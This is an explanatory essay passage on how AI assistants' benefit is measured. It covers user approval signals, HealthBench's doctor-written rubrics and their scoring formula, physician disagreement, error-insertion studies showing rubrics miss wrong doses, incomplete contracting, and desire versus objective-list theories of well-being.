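The same selection affects research on approval. Researchers can compare users' ratings with actual success only on tasks where success can be measured, so their results may not apply to advice or letters. Chatterji and colleagues looked for signs of satisfaction in ChatGPT users' next messages. Good reactions were 2.7 times as common as bad ones for technical help, and more than seven times as common for self-expression. ChatGPT may be worse at technical help, but a programmer can also run the code and come back to complain within minutes, whereas someone given bad career advice has not yet seen the result. If that explains part of the difference, approval is less informative about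 advice than about code.

### How a rubric scores an open task

A *rubric* turns an open task into a list of criteria, each worth a certain number of points. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics to score answers in 5,000 health conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* puts the number of distinct criteria at 48,562. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a UK government version of the test, describes how it works:

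1. The developers collect realistic conversations that end with a message from a patient or a health worker. Language models generated some of them, and people trying to expose models' weaknesses produced others.
2. Doctors write criteria for each conversation. In all, 262 doctors with experience in 60 countries took part.
3. They give each criterion between −10 and +10 points. Negative points are for things a good answer should not do.
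4. The model being tested writes the next reply.
5. A second model, the grader, reads the conversation and the reply and decides whether the reply meets each criterion. It considers one criterion at a time.
6. A program adds up the points for the criteria met and divides by the total number of positive points available.

If $p_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

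$$S = \frac{\sum_i p_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i}$$

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example from a test of their company's medical assistant. A health worker says that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and that his blood pressure is falling. The assistant recommended fluids and more clotting factor but didn't say to call for help. The last two columns show how other replies would have scored:

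| Criterion | Points | Actual reply | Same reply, call for help at the end | Same reply, call for help at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first two sentences | +10 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Fails to say to call for help | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions fluids | +7 | +7 | +7 | +7 |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score (out of 25) | | −12% | 28% | 68% |

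One sentence can therefore change the score by 80 percentage points. That may well be right in an emergency, but it happens because the doctors chose both to reward the call for help and to penalise its absence.

Evaluators also have to choose how to treat negative scores. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each one to zero, so a reply with a negative score would count the same as a blank one. Inspect Evals keeps individual negative scores and applies the zero limit only to the average, so a harmful reply can offset some of the credit for good ones.

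### What a rubric makes objective

Doctors who apply the same fixed criteria to the same reply agree only moderately. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors on 34 widely used criteria. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two doctors marking at random at that rate would have disagreed in about 35% of cases.

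Differences in how strict the doctors were explained only 2.4% of the variation, and missing information mattered more. Doctors split on 28% of cases where the user had left out relevant facts or written unclearly, but on only about 13% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, the same rate as for straightforward cases. Clearer scenarios would therefore help, though missing or unclear information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, links disagreement to replies that sound plausible but leave details such as follow-up plans implicit.

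The automatic grader agrees with doctors about as often as doctors agree with one another. GPT-4.1, the original grader, scored 0.709 for agreement with doctors, on a scale where 1 is perfect and met and unmet criteria count equally. Doctors' scores for agreement with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the subject.

None of this shows that the doctors chose the right criteria. Graders can apply a rubric consistently and still disagree about whether it is a good one. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, found this pattern in language models' judgments on HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 conversations with clinicians. The models' judgments agreed closely on whether replies met the criteria (0.74 to 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but poorly on which criteria were faulty, for example too rigid or too vague (0.08 to 0.30).

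The weights are equally open to dispute. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench weights its criteria "without a transparent rationale". *GAPS* takes its own criteria from medical guidelines, which makes them easier to trace, but someone still has to decide how much each one counts.

Splitting a criterion into parts can change the score. Suppose a reply earns six points for giving at least one of three pieces of advice. If the rubric instead gives two points for each piece, a reply with only one drops from six to two. When Dixit and Hosseini split such criteria, scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 percentage points. Splitting criteria that had required *all* the items raised scores by 19 percentage points. Neither version is necessarily wrong, since the doctor may have thought one piece of advice was enough.

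However, the ranking of the six models stayed the same. A rubric score may therefore be more reliable for choosing between models than for judging how good one is. This evidence is limited, because the experiment only divided existing criteria and did not test what would happen if other doctors wrote new ones.

Doctors who wrote replies without AI scored 0.13 on HealthBench, compared with 0.49 for the best models of April 2025. The choice of criteria may also help to explain this gap, which seems too large to reflect the quality of the advice alone. About 39% of the criteria concern completeness and only 8% concern clear communication, so a doctor who writes three useful sentences is likely to score lower than a model that writes a page. Doctors who could use those models scored 0.48, a large gain over working alone, but on a test that rewards thoroughness.

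### Why no list of criteria is complete

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* explains why careful drafting can't remove the problem. Even a simple contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 leaves things out. The buyer doesn't intend to pay if the peas are rotten, and the seller doesn't intend to deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop. People can't foresee every situation, and describing all the ones they can foresee would cost too much. Some conditions are also impossible for an outsider to verify.

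Incomplete contracts work because people share norms that fill the gaps. Suppose a worker's contract pays her for each box she carries across a room and doesn't mention the vase that someone later puts in her way. She walks around it because she knows other people would blame her for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase.

Adding "don't break vases" to the robot's instructions wouldn't be enough. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody will care about the vase, unless it is sacred to those people, in which case they may care very much. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore argue that AI systems need to learn to predict what a community would condemn in a given situation, since nobody can write down all of the community's norms.

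They also point out that people sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. The same approach suits the nurse who was unsure what job she wanted. An evaluator could record her goals at the start, let her revise them, and ask her to explain each change. That wouldn't rule out manipulation, but it would show when her goals changed and what the assistant had said just before.

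A rubric, like a contract, leaves some things unspecified. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model insert one medical error, such as a dose a hundred times too high, into each of a set of answers and leave the rest unchanged. Clinicians reviewed a sample, and in 80% of their reviews they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. But on HealthBench and two similar benchmarks, the most common result was no change in the score.

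HealthBench scored the original answer higher only 60% of the time, counting ties as half, when guessing would give 50%. HealthBench Professional did little better than guessing, perhaps because it has about two criteria per question and HealthBench has 11. Rubrics were better at catching errors their writers expected, such as telling a patient with chest pain to wait. Wrong doses were among the errors they caught least often, although all the clinicians agreed that these mattered.

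Farrow and colleagues found that general criteria, such as "the advice is medically correct", were even worse than specific ones at separating the two versions, although in principle they let the grader fill the gaps, as shared norms do for the worker. Checking each claim with a web search worked better. It caught the error in about 78% of the answers where the rubric had missed it. But it also flagged something in 55% of the original answers, and since nobody had checked those for errors, it isn't clear how many of the flags were false alarms.

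### Ruling out clear failures

An incomplete criterion can still be useful, because people who disagree about the best answer often agree about the worst ones. The tenant's letter should ask for the right amount, go to the right landlord, and not admit to damage she didn't cause. A letter that fails any of these checks is bad, however well it reads. Similarly, an evaluator can reject the father's third car without knowing how much he values safety.

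Suppose 15 of every 100 tenants make one of these mistakes when writing alone, and 5 do with an assistant. That is good evidence that the assistant prevents ten clear failures per 100 letters. It isn't an estimate of the total benefit, because the assistant might also have made the other letters more persuasive or blander, and the checks can't detect either change.

The experiment with inserted errors limits this defence, because rubrics often missed wrong doses, which are clear failures. A partial criterion therefore works best for tasks that usually fail in a few familiar ways. For medical advice, evaluators also need people or separate fact-checking tools to look for errors that nobody listed.

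### When the user's goal was a mistake

Even a complete criterion can fail to measure benefit if the user wanted the wrong thing. Suppose a man asks an assistant to help him win a promotion. It plans his 70-hour weeks and rehearses the interview with him, and he gets the job. A checker would record a success. Six months later, he finds that the job consists mostly of budget meetings, which he hates, and he wishes he had never applied.

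Whether the assistant benefited him depends partly on what benefit is. According to the *desire theory*, people are better off when they get what they want. Under the simplest version of this theory, the promotion was a benefit because he wanted it and got it. Under a more careful version, only what he would have wanted if he had known the relevant facts counts, so the promotion was no benefit. According to the *objective list theory*, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Friendship, health and knowledge are common examples.

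The two views are easier to tell apart if we change the story so that he loves the new job. He has lost touch with all his friends, but he doesn't miss them and would make the same choice again with full knowledge. The views would score the two stories like this:

| | He wanted it | He would have wanted it if informed | Objective list that includes friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
| He hates the new job | Benefit | No benefit | Probably a loss |
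| He loves it and doesn't miss his friends | Benefit | Benefit | Possibly a loss |

The simple desire theory is the easiest to measure, because an evaluator can ask what the user wants and check whether he gets it. But it counts wants that rest on false beliefs, including beliefs the assistant gave him. The informed version avoids this, but nobody can observe what he would want if he knew the relevant facts. Asking him again after six months in the job is a reasonable substitute, though people adjust to what they have and may defend choices they have already made.

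The objective list theory can explain why someone might be badly off without noticing. Its main difficulty is deciding what belongs on the list and how much each item counts. Doctors face the same difficulty when they write a rubric, but it is more serious for the list, because an assistant that followed someone else's list could override a choice the user fully understood.

An assistant can often help without settling which theory of well-being is correct. If it had asked the man what he would do all day in the new job, he might have looked into it and decided not to apply. His chance of promotion would have fallen, but he would have been better off. Asking could count as help under the desire theory because it gives him information, and under the objective list theory because it may protect his health and friendships.

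HealthBench contains a smaller version of this conflict. In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a user demands a final cause for a headache and refuses to give more information. The rubric awards five points for expressing suitable uncertainty, and five for answering the question and recommending professional advice. A confident guess would give the user what he asked for but lose points. Both theories can support this scoring, since he presumably wants the true cause. The theories have different implications only if he understands the risk and would still rather have a guess than see a doctor. The desire theory then favours giving him the guess, clearly labelled as one, while a theory on which health is good for him whether or not he wants it may still favour sending him to the doctor.
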